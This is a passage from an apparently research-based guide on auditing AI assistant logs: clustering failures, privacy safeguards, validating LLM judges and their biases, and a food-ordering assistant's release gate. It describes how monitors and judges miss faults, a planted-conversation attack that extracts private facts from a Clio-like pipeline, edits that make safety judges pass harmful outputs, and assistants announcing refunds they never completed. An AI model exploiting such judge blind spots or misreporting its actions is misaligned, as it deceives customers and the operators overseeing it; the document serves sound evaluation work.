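Accuracy on the ordinary topics stayed above 92% in all 15 languages tested. These are good results for identifying what people asked for, but it is much easier to tell "financial planning" from "theological questions" than to tell a completed refund from one that the assistant only announced. The most common fault in the summaries could also hide failures, because the model sometimes left out some requests in long conversations on several topics. If a customer gets a refund but fails to change a delivery address, the failed request may be lost at the first stage.

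Tamkin and colleagues came closest to finding failure patterns when they examined Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate the harmfulness of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to systematic mistakes. The classifiers had flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and harmless requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

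This method assumes that Claude's ratings are right, and they did correlate well with human ratings (0.84) on 200 conversations. An operator can adapt the method to avoid that assumption by comparing two measures and reading the conversations where they differ. For example, the kettle shop could look for clusters of conversations that its judge nearly always passes but after which customers often contact the shop again.

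### From topics to failures

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against adapting Clio by changing the question from "What did the user ask for?" to "What did the assistant do wrong?" A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and the clusters will exaggerate how often things go wrong. If 200 of 10,000 conversations contain a real failure, the model will report 10,000 problems, and 9,800 of them will be trivial or invented.

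Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering. The second method saves work but misses any relevant conversations that the classifier misses. Cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated, because the naming instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly and to prefer clusters that do so.

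The wording of the question matters for the same reason. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a collection of public conversations they could read themselves. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations, which include less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that the question was badly phrased. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations behind a category.

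Even an accurate category may not describe a failure. The Stanford team found that people often experience friction when working with Claude, but that much of this friction helps them clarify what they want. A cluster of conversations in which users corrected the assistant three times could therefore include both botched drafts and good collaborations.

Huang and colleagues point out that clustering failures by embeddings of the question alone groups them by subject and mixes different kinds of error. They therefore have a model compare each wrong answer with the correct one and describe the error, then embed that description together with the question. Their clustering algorithm can leave out cases that fit no cluster, whereas k-means assigns every case to one. To name a cluster, they show a model a few typical failures, along with borderline failures paired with the most similar questions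 that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help the naming model describe where the pattern stops.

The method uses test questions with verified answers, and most logs have no verified answers. The kettle shop would need a judge to describe the errors by comparing each transcript with the tool results and the returns policy. If the judge misapplies the policy, the same mistake will recur across conversations and form a cluster that looks like a real failure by the assistant.

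### Whether model-made categories match human ones

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether automatic methods could rediscover failure patterns that were already known. They used exam questions that people had labelled by subject or by the school skill required, and measured two properties of each labelled group:

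coverage = failures in the group / all failures

error ratio = failures in the group / successes in the group

A group counted as a known pattern if the model got at least one question wrong for every two it got right (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

Coverage and error ratio also help engineers decide what to repair. Suppose the shop has 60 failures in 1,000 conversations. Refund requests account for 45 failures and 455 successes, so their coverage is 75% but their error ratio is only 0.1. Orders paid by gift card account for 24 failures and 16 successes, so their coverage is 40% and their error ratio is 1.5. The gift card group gives an engineer a much better idea of where to look, even though it covers fewer failures.

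Giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common came close to recovering the known patterns. An existing method that clusters embeddings and has a model describe each cluster did not come close. Another embedding method did best of the four on mathematics subjects and worst on health subjects. The task was no easier with one pattern to find than with five.

This is limited support for model-made categories, because another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored how well the descriptions matched. The human labels also described the questions, not the errors. A label like "linear equations" identifies the kind of question a model fails on, but a customer support team usually needs to know what the assistant did.

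General-purpose models can also miss distinctions that matter in a particular product. *Exploring User Dissatisfaction* (Mahato, Kumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to classify failures of a Samsung smartphone assistant. GPT-4 treated "mute volume" and "decrease volume" as the same request, but they are different actions on the phone, and doing one instead of the other is a failure.

Models can produce useful categories when people do the final sorting and test the result. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of pairs of AI agents solving puzzles together, clustered 700 model-written descriptions of failures into 16 themes. The researchers grouped these into four faults, such as failing to ask the partner for missing facts, and had a judge look for each fault in both successful and failed attempts. All four distinguished failures from successes. Adding an instruction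 against each fault closed a substantial part of the gap between pairs and single agents. That improvement is better evidence for the categories than a plausible name, because it shows that they correspond to something a developer can change.

Categories also need to stay stable if the operator wants to follow them over time. Chance can change them between runs, because k-means usually starts from random centres and Clio's naming model ran at a setting that lets its wording vary. Tamkin and colleagues published checks of accuracy, but none compares two runs on the same conversations. They also note that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. A failure with 600 cases could therefore appear as three clusters of 200 and rank below a failure with 300 cases in one cluster.

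An operator can test whether clusters are stable by running the pipeline twice on the same logs. If 270 of the 300 conversations in a "false refund" cluster are grouped together again, the pattern is probably real enough to investigate. If they are split among six clusters, the operator shouldn't report the original cluster's size on a dashboard. To track trends, the operator should write a definition of each pattern, have a judge apply the same definition every month, and correct the counts for the judge's known errors. New clusters can suggest patterns to add.

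### Privacy and rare failures

Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The first model leaves identifying details out of the summaries, and the system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that names the clusters has instructions to omit private information, and a final model removes any cluster description that still contains it. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples.

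The minimum cluster size also hides rare failures. If a system drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, then in a sample of 100,000 it can't report a failure that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 conversations, even if the models summarise and group every case perfectly. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it turns off the minimum sizes and the final audit and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. An organisation looking for rare failures could likewise let a small, trained team see the underlying conversations, if its privacy policy permits.

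Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that these layers can fail together. They tested their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and found that an attacker could plant conversations to make the system reveal private facts about another user, and that the auditing model didn't reliably catch this. Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, because an attacker would have to get through random sampling and human review without knowing when a study was taking place. Anthropic also gave privacy testers from Imperial College London two weeks with the outside researchers' results, and the testers couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this test didn't cover their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn a study's details. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster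 substantially, which will also hide more of the rare patterns.

Newer systems offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing one person's data can hardly change the probability of any result. For logs D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, the system M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 0.1, including one person's data makes no result more than about 11% more likely. Some versions let the probability exceed this limit by a tiny amount.

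*Urania* (2025) applies this idea to a pipeline like Clio's and describes clusters using only keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) first releases protected statistics, then uses a language model only to put them into words. It also considers people who contribute many conversations and so can affect several clusters at once. The privacy guarantee limits what an operator can learn about rare failures, because a system that hides whether any one customer was in the logs must also obscure a fault that affected only three.

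### AsTrix and the credit for repairs

Mahato and colleagues describe AsTrix (Assisted Triage and Fix), which finds failed conversations with Samsung's assistant, sorts them by type and helps developers repair them. It is one of the few systems with published figures from before and after its use.

In October 2022, human language experts read about 8,750 user requests from the 25 most used areas of the phone and identified five main kinds of failure. The assistant misheard speech, couldn't handle two requests in one sentence, chose the wrong app, chose the wrong action within an app, or lost its connection to the server.

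Small trained models and simple rules then count the failures. One classifier picks out conversations that suggest dissatisfaction, and detectors check these for each kind of failure in a fixed order. A conversation goes into the first category that matches, so one with both a misheard word and a server error counts only as misheard. Experts review the conversations that match no category. Finally, a language model writes variations of the failed requests, and developers use these variations to retrain the assistant.

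Between June 2022 and March 2024, the share of tasks that the assistant completed rose from 83.1% to 92.6%, so the failure rate fell by more than half. But the paper doesn't explain how the team measured completion, and there was no comparison group without AsTrix. Samsung could also have improved the assistant in other ways during that time, and users could have learned which requests worked.

The paper's own counts make the improvement harder to interpret. The percentages below are shares of all the records that the classifier checked.

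| | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dissatisfied | 26.3% | 27.3% | 30.5% |
| Wrong app or action | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Network or server error | 12.4% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| No category found | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |

Dissatisfaction rose while task completion was supposedly improving. The classifier had learned to recognise dissatisfaction from conversations with failed tasks, so the two measures should have moved in opposite directions. False alarms don't explain the gap between the failure rate and the share of records flagged as dissatisfied. If 7.4% of tasks failed, and the classifier correctly flagged 90% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag about 16% of records, roughly half the share it actually flagged. The two figures may come from different samples or use different definitions of failure.

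About 80% of the failures that AsTrix could categorise were network or server errors, which retraining on new phrases can't fix. Retraining could fix wrong apps and actions, but these became slightly more common. Mistral-7B-v0.2, the language model that wrote the variations, came out in December 2023, so it can't explain most of a rise that began in 2022. AsTrix's monthly monitoring, which the team started in June 2022, may still have helped developers see what to fix. The published figures don't show how many of the 9.5 percentage points came from that monitoring.

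An operator can get a clearer answer by releasing each repair to a random half of its users. If the kettle shop corrects the message that its payment software returns after a time-out, it can compare how often the assistant falsely announces a refund to users in each half over the same two weeks. Other changes to the assistant would affect both halves equally, so a lower rate among users who received the repair would be evidence that it worked.

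## Agreement with human raters and detection of real failures

An operator that counts failures or tests a repair relies on its judge to recognise a bad conversation. The usual evidence that a judge can do this is that its verdicts match people's. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The judge agrees with people on a labelled sample.
2. The people's labels are right.
3. The sample resembles live traffic.
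4. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary conversations also agrees with them about failures.

If all four premises hold, the operator can trust the judge on conversations that nobody has read. The best-known evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. That result supports only the first premise, so an operator who cites it to defend its own judge is assuming the other three.

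### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. For example, a judge that passes every conversation is perfectly reliable but detects no failures.

Reliability is the easier of the two to test. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated individual answers ten times each, with some randomness in their sampling, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent rating of the same answer. Operators can reduce this variation by turning the randomness down, but the model may then give the same wrong rating each time.

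A judge can also answer its prompt correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of collaborating AI agents in which a judge was meant to count false assertions. The judge instead counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it could attribute a teammate's error to the agent that reported it. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when scored in the same way, so a better model would not have solved it. At the kettle shop, such a judge might penalise the assistant for telling a customer that the tracking page wrongly shows a parcel as delivered.

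*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why statistics from educational testing can't replace human labels in assessing judges, as some researchers have tried to make them do. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, and so knew the right verdict on every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, so it mostly describes the answers. Only comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones revealed that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected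 just 0.1% of those present.

### What an agreement figure measures

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three public collections. MT-Bench labels which answer people preferred, JudgeBench labels which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

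On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33 and 41 points below its raw agreement with people. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts: the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If all three were equally common, random raters would agree a third of the time, and Gemini's kappa would be

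κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Under the same assumption about chance, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. The judge might therefore pick a clear winner between two versions of an operator's assistant when customers would notice no difference. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the average gaps were 24 and 10 points, close to what chance alone would produce with two equally common labels.

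The ranking of the judges also depended on the collection.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) |

According to the paper's abstract, the largest shift in rank was 14 places, but in its full table Llama 3.3 70B fell 15. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little because the kappas of all 21 judges fall within a 14-point range there, compared with a 60-point range on JudgeBench. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have similar kappas on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4's is almost twice as high when the labels record correctness. A shop checking whether refund answers follow its policy needs a judge that recognises correct answers, and a good score for predicting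 people's preferences is poor evidence that a judge can do so.

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts with randomness switched off. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, yet both favoured answers by their position. When every pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away, while Claude Opus 4.6's was within half a point. Position can't affect a judge that grades one conversation at a time, but other fixed biases can. For example, a judge that always treats the words "refund issued" as proof of a refund would be just as consistent.

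In 2023, two of the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested nearly always preferred answers padded with a repeated list. Length seemed to matter very little in the 21-judge study, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering. The low correlation is also surprising if people tend to prefer longer answers, because a judge that agrees with them should then show some correlation with length. Operators still have reason to check their own judges for length bias.

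### Whether the human labels are right

A judge can match many human labels without understanding the answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple predictors given only the surface form of two answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Attempts to remove such clues can create new ones. RewardBench's designers controlled for length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so a program that always chose the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time.

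Human raters also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently read 80 test conversations with a food-ordering assistant. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If an operator used only the labels from the person who reported 9, a judge that found every defect would appear to raise false alarms.

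In other cases people disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. Suppose the kettle shop's assistant offers a discount before mentioning the refund that the policy allows, and the customer accepts. One reviewer may pass the conversation because the customer was happy, and another may fail it because the customer should have heard about the refund first. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when reviewers have to choose one label in such cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how the labels arise:

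o = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the shares of reviewers who, after careful reading, would accept only "pass", only "fail" or either. E adds lapses of attention, F describes how reviewers who would accept either verdict choose between them, and o is the split of labels that the operator sees. An even split can mean that half the reviewers insist on "pass" and half on "fail", so the shop has to settle a dispute about its policy. It can also mean that all of them would accept either verdict, so the grade hardly matters.

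Requiring reviewers to choose a single verdict can lead an operator to pick the worse judge. In a hypothetical sample of 100 conversations, 60 have a clear verdict, and reviewers would accept either pass or fail on the other 40. Because the form allows only one answer, the reviewers pass all 40. A judge that fails any of those 40 is then counted as disagreeing with the reviewers, even though they would have accepted its verdict.

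| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear cases | 60 | 45 |
| Verdict on the 40 borderline cases | Fails them all | Passes them all |
| Agreement with the reviewers' labels | 60% | 85% |
| Verdicts that the reviewers would accept | 100% | 85% |

The shop would choose Judge B, although Judge A never gave an unreasonable verdict. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating with forced choices could select a judge as much as 31% worse than the one selected when people could mark every reasonable answer. The problem disappears when each conversation has one clear verdict. A shop can find out how often its conversations lack one by adding "either verdict is defensible" to its review form.

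### From a labelled sample to real failures

Labelled samples can be easier than live traffic, and this was probably true of the feedback transcripts Anthropic used to check its task-success measure. Many judges are less consistent on harder material. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench comparisons and 17% of comparisons on the harder JudgeBench. The two strongest judges were more consistent on JudgeBench, changing about 2% of their verdicts compared with about 4% on MT-Bench.

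An operator can mostly solve this problem by labelling a random sample of its own logs, and a new one when the assistant or its customers change. But a random sample contains few failures, which makes it hard to test the fourth premise, the one with the most evidence against it.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would classify about 907 correctly, fewer than the 925 it would get right by accepting everything.

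Using more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Counting a piece as invalid when at least four judges rejected it raised this to 31%, so most of the models were missing the same errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than any other single judge, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would catch 40 of the invalid ones and wrongly reject about 150 valid ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the JudgeBench results suggest that newer ones are much better at recognising errors. An operator still has to measure sensitivity separately.

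Researchers can get enough failures by creating them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers edited the claims, and people decided which edits should change the verdict. When the judges were set to be comparably stable, they kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that left the substance alone, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to detect that a claim had become broader than that it had become more certain. One broader claim, for example, extended a finding from a single basin to all basins.

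A shop's judge could have the same weakness with promises. "Your refund should arrive this week" and "your refund will definitely arrive this week" are about the same refund, but the shop can't guarantee the second. To test for this, the shop can take conversations that its reviewers passed, change one fact or promise in each so that the conversation should fail, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. The shop also needs to test harmless edits, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would pass the first test.

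### The case against relying on judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that researchers adopted model judges before testing them properly. It questions four assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale well and save money.

Chehbouni and colleagues' main argument concerns the first assumption. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which establishes validity only if the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues use the example of SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Researchers who later tested judges on SummEval used other scales and had the judges score one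 summary at a time or choose between two. Some defined fluency differently or not at all. A correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores therefore doesn't show what either set measures.

They also cite evidence that models replace the criteria in their prompts with their own interpretations and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. In one study, small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to rate up to 100% of them as safe. On cost, they compare judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers first welcomed it as a cheap source of human labels, then found that data quality declined and that its workers were poorly paid.

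Defenders of judges can answer that a judge is valid only for a particular use. A judge may be poor at measuring "helpfulness" but good at detecting refunds announced after a time-out. Several of the same researchers adopt this view in a later paper, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which calls for judges to be assessed for a specific purpose and audience. It offers 45 questions for people who build judges, including who will use the results and what the criteria leave out.

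Some evidence suggests that narrow judges can work. In *NC-Bench* (2026), judges decided whether a model responded appropriately to a conversational move, such as a request to repeat something. Two model judges each agreed with a human annotator on 95% of the pass/fail results, with kappas of about 0.90. The test was small, with 60 responses and one annotator. JudgeBench provides better support because its labels record objective correctness and so largely avoid the objection about human taste. The two best judges on it reached kappas of 0.84 and 0.88.

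The objection about human labels also applies to human evaluation, so a shop can't avoid it by going back to human reviewers.

This reply works for narrow questions with checkable answers. The criticism still applies to broad qualities such as helpfulness, because nobody has established what the human scores measure. The reply also rules out the usual shortcut of relying on a benchmark result. If validity depends on the use, a shop can't justify its refund judge with a good result on MT-Bench and has to test the judge itself. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for much the same and conclude that judges are valuable when people use them properly.

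### The ordering assistant and its release gate

Zhang and colleagues at the company Lumivate tested a judge in an operator's own pipeline. The assistant takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. It searches the menu, fills a cart and must get explicit confirmation before placing an order. For the study, it served a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated the conversations, called rounds, by choosing a scenario, a language and a length of five to nine customer turns.

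Three automatic systems processed each round:

- The judge gave a pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, for brand voice and for personalisation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug.
- A ledger stored cases that failed any of the three scores, so that developers could test them again.
- The release gate gave the verdict that could block a release. It failed a round only if the assistant crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule.

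Human reviewers then read the full rounds, including tool calls.

| Rounds | What the reviewers found | What the gate reportedly caught |
|---|---|---|
| 166 to 196 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 patterns, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%) |
| 166 to 265 | 23 defects and 7 further patterns | 0 of the 23 defects (0% to 14%) |

The two rows are hard to reconcile. If they number the same rounds, the first batch is part of the second, in which the gate failed no rounds. The two patterns credited to the gate therefore probably came from the ledger. A later batch of 160 rounds produced 147 suspected problems. A second reviewer, instructed to refute them, confirmed 85. Several were faults that the developers thought they had fixed, and the gate had missed those too.

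The gate missed the defects because it did not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, and the gate passed every one. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the assistant had stopped responding. It passed all 144 rounds in which the assistant responded and the judge wrote a note.

The scores were also misleading. Of the 125 notes, 114 described faults with the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of these as "brand voice". Its form had no categories for tracking the order, respecting limits, recovering from problems or safety, although half of the 30 patterns that reviewers confirmed during the whole project belonged in those categories. A developer who looked only at the scores would have tried to improve the assistant's tone.

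Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge detected many of the defects but the pipeline discarded its notes. The notes don't fully support this, because nobody checked how many were right. The judge wrote notes on 125 of the 220 rounds (57%). Between them, the two people who read 80 test conversations found defects in only 16 (20%). If a fifth of the 220 rounds had defects, at least 81 of the 125 notes were false alarms. Connecting the notes directly to the gate would then have blocked more sound rounds than faulty ones.

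The study has other limits. It covers one company's assistant, with an unnamed judge model and small batches. A single analyst established the 23 defects, and a keyword search sorted the notes by subject. The program that generated the conversations also favoured scenarios with complicated orders and cancellations, so the gate might do better on ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the broken connection between scores and gate in the software, so that finding doesn't depend on any of these limits. Because of the broken connection, a failure rate of zero from this gate contained no information about quality, and no statistical correction could have recovered the true rate from it.

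### Noticing, recording and acting

When a failure gets past an automatic check, the operator needs to know where the process broke down.

| Problem | Example at the kettle shop | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't notice the fault | It passes a refund announced after a time-out | Plant the fault in sound conversations and compare the verdicts | Show the judge the tool results and tell it to check them |
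| The judge doesn't record the fault properly | It describes the time-out but fails the reply for "tone" | Compare its explanations with its labels | Add the missing category |
| Nobody acts on the record | It reports a false refund, but the release goes ahead | Send a known failure through the whole pipeline | Connect the label to the gate or to a reviewer |

Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels can't separate the first two problems from each other or detect the third. Even if Lumivate's judge had agreed perfectly with its reviewers, the company could still have released every defective version.

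A high flag rate also doesn't prove that a judge notices faults, because it may flag sound runs too. At the simulated refund desk, Mohammadi therefore subtracted a judge's flag rate on sound runs from its flag rate on the same runs with a fault planted in them. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome, but that was only 39 percentage points above its rate on the sound runs. It flagged 45% of the faults that left the outcome unchanged, which was 5 points above its rate on the sound runs. Lumivate could apply the same measure to its judge's notes before letting them block a release.

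AI agents can also fail to use evidence of a mistake that they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Adding a judge's observations to the record therefore won't help unless something acts on them.

### Faults that span several turns

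In one of Lumivate's scenarios, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. "Your order is confirmed" is a normal reply, so the judge can detect the fault only by comparing it with the allergy and the drinks in the cart. In another scenario, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then confirms "my order". The judge has to determine which order the customer means and whether the assistant has changed it in the meantime.

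Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's chance of catching a fault as medium when a single turn reveals it, as with a reply in the wrong language, and close to none when the evidence spans the whole session. These ratings are rough and describe what got through the pipeline. The judge's notes were mostly about confirmations and carts, so it could evidently write about such faults, correctly or not.

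Tests on longer records of agents' work give better evidence that these faults are hard to detect. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy in finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, while their accuracy in judging individual steps fell by only 4 to 13 points. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also found that seven models became worse at identifying the decisive error as records grew longer. Failed runs in its sample contained 7.6 errors on average, only one of which was decisive, so a judge could easily report a real but harmless error and miss the decisive one. Longer runs may also involve harder tasks, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

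A fault that spans turns is a mismatch between messages, and the number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of messages. Going from 10 messages to 18 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 153. A judge with general instructions has to find the few pairs that matter, such as the message about the allergy and the confirmation.

Ordinary software can do much of this work. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge a running record of the cart, the latest offer and any allergies, although they haven't tested the idea. Mohammadi got better results by having a judge check every step, which suggests that a running record could help. The kettle shop could similarly record the order number, the amount and the status of the refund after every turn. Its judge would then only have to compare each promise with the refund's status at that moment.

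## Judges that favour familiar style or their own model family

A judge that has the order record, the returns policy and a running note of the refund's status can still pass a bad reply because the reply looks thorough, comes from the judge's own model family, or contains a mistake the judge would also have made. People call all three problems "bias", but they have different causes and distort an operator's figures in different ways.

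| Problem | Example | When the judge grades one conversation | When it compares two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for surface features | A long, warm, neatly formatted reply leaves out the refund | The reply passes | The longer or tidier answer wins |
| Self-preference | The judge rates replies from its own model family above equally good ones | Its grades are too generous | The wrong version of the assistant may win |
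| Shared error | The assistant says an American kettle needs only a plug adapter to work in Britain, and the judge believes it too | The failure goes unreported | The answer with the error may win |

Self-preference is most harmful in comparisons, including comparisons between two success rates, where the judge never sees two answers side by side. Suppose a judge from the same family as the shop's assistant passes 92% of conversations, while an unbiased judge would pass 88%. As long as the shop keeps both models, every month's figure is about four points too high, but the trend is still usable. If the shop moves its assistant to another company's model that is just as good, the pass rate falls to 88% and the new model looks worse.

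Errors that the judge shares with the assistant are a serious problem when the judge grades one answer on its own, because nothing in the conversation contradicts them. In a comparison, a correct second answer at least casts doubt on the false claim.

### Length, formatting and tone

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. But a longer summary can cover more of the article, and people also tend to rate longer summaries higher, so some of this preference may be reasonable.

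*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures length bias more directly by using pairs of answers that people had called a tie. When a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. The 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length, so an operator can't assume that its own judge does or doesn't have this bias.

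*Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. On a set of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% average for two people who looked at the same pairs. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and numbered steps can make instructions easier for a customer to follow. Even so, a shop that switched its assistant from paragraphs to bullet points could raise its scores far more than its customers' opinion of the assistant.

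These studies all used comparisons, but surface features also affect single grades. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on a study led by the University of Cambridge in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 761 undergraduate essays. All three were oversensitive to length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Their marks matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time, and they gave excellent essays a few points less than the examiners did and weak essays a few points more. When the researchers submitted the same essay again, the mark hardly changed. A model that graded support replies this way would give consistent scores but rate the worst replies too highly.

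An operator's checks can easily miss this kind of bias, because surface features are often a good guide to quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. In the original data, the answer that looked more informative was worse in only 32% of cases, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If most of the shop's detailed replies are good, a judge that rewards detail will agree with reviewers on a random sample but still pass the detailed replies that are wrong.

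Human labels reveal such a bias only if the labellers don't share it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. The shop can avoid this problem by having reviewers check each promise against the payment records before grading the reply.

### Why familiar text might score higher

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described the tendency of judges to favour their own answers and called it self-enhancement. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) then found that models that were better at distinguishing their own text from text by others also favoured it more. This suggested that a judge might favour a text because it recognises it as its own.

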